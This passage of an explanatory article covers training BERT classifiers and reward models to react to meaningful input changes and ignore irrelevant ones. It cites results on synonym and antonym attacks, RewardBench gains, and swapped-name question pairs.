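| Both kinds of pair, triplet loss | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |

Training on both kinds of pair made BERT more resistant to both attacks than normal training did, so a model can gain invariance without losing sensitivity. However, this training protected against synonym attacks much less than SAFER did. Training for invariance doesn't always reduce sensitivity either, since A2T lowered the success rate of synonym attacks by 15 points and left that of antonym attacks about the same. Accuracy varied by less than one point across all five methods, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed these differences.

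The training and the test both swapped a word for its antonym. BERT may therefore have learned to react to antonyms in particular, and the gain may not extend to edits that change a number or a name.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, apply the idea to reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a chatbot to write better ones. A reward model may prefer long or neatly formatted answers because people often do. If it gives two answers the scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that it prefers the first is

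P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

For sensitivity training, a language model rewrites an answer to make one relevant quality, such as factual accuracy, better or worse. The target for P is 1 for the better version. Invariance training pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the target is 0.5, which requires equal scores. For example, an answer that names Canberra as Australia's capital should score higher than one that names Sydney, but the two should score the same if the question is how to bake bread.

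The usual cross-entropy loss for a target t, −t log P − (1 − t) log(1 − P), is lowest when P equals t. A reward model that gives every answer the same score always has P = 0.5, so it minimizes the loss on ties, where t = 0.5, but fails on every pair in which one answer is better.

This training improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The gains reached 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. The trained models were also more robust on reWordBench, which transforms the inputs. Srivastava and colleagues measured both sensitivity and invariance, but on separate benchmarks rather than matched pairs.

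Adding both kinds of pair doesn't help if a model can tell them apart by a superficial pattern. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe two sets of question pairs in which two names are swapped. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. Models trained on only one of these sets did very poorly on the other, probably because they had learned to associate swapped names with a single label. The training data therefore needs examples in which the same visible change sometimes alters the answer and sometimes doesn't.
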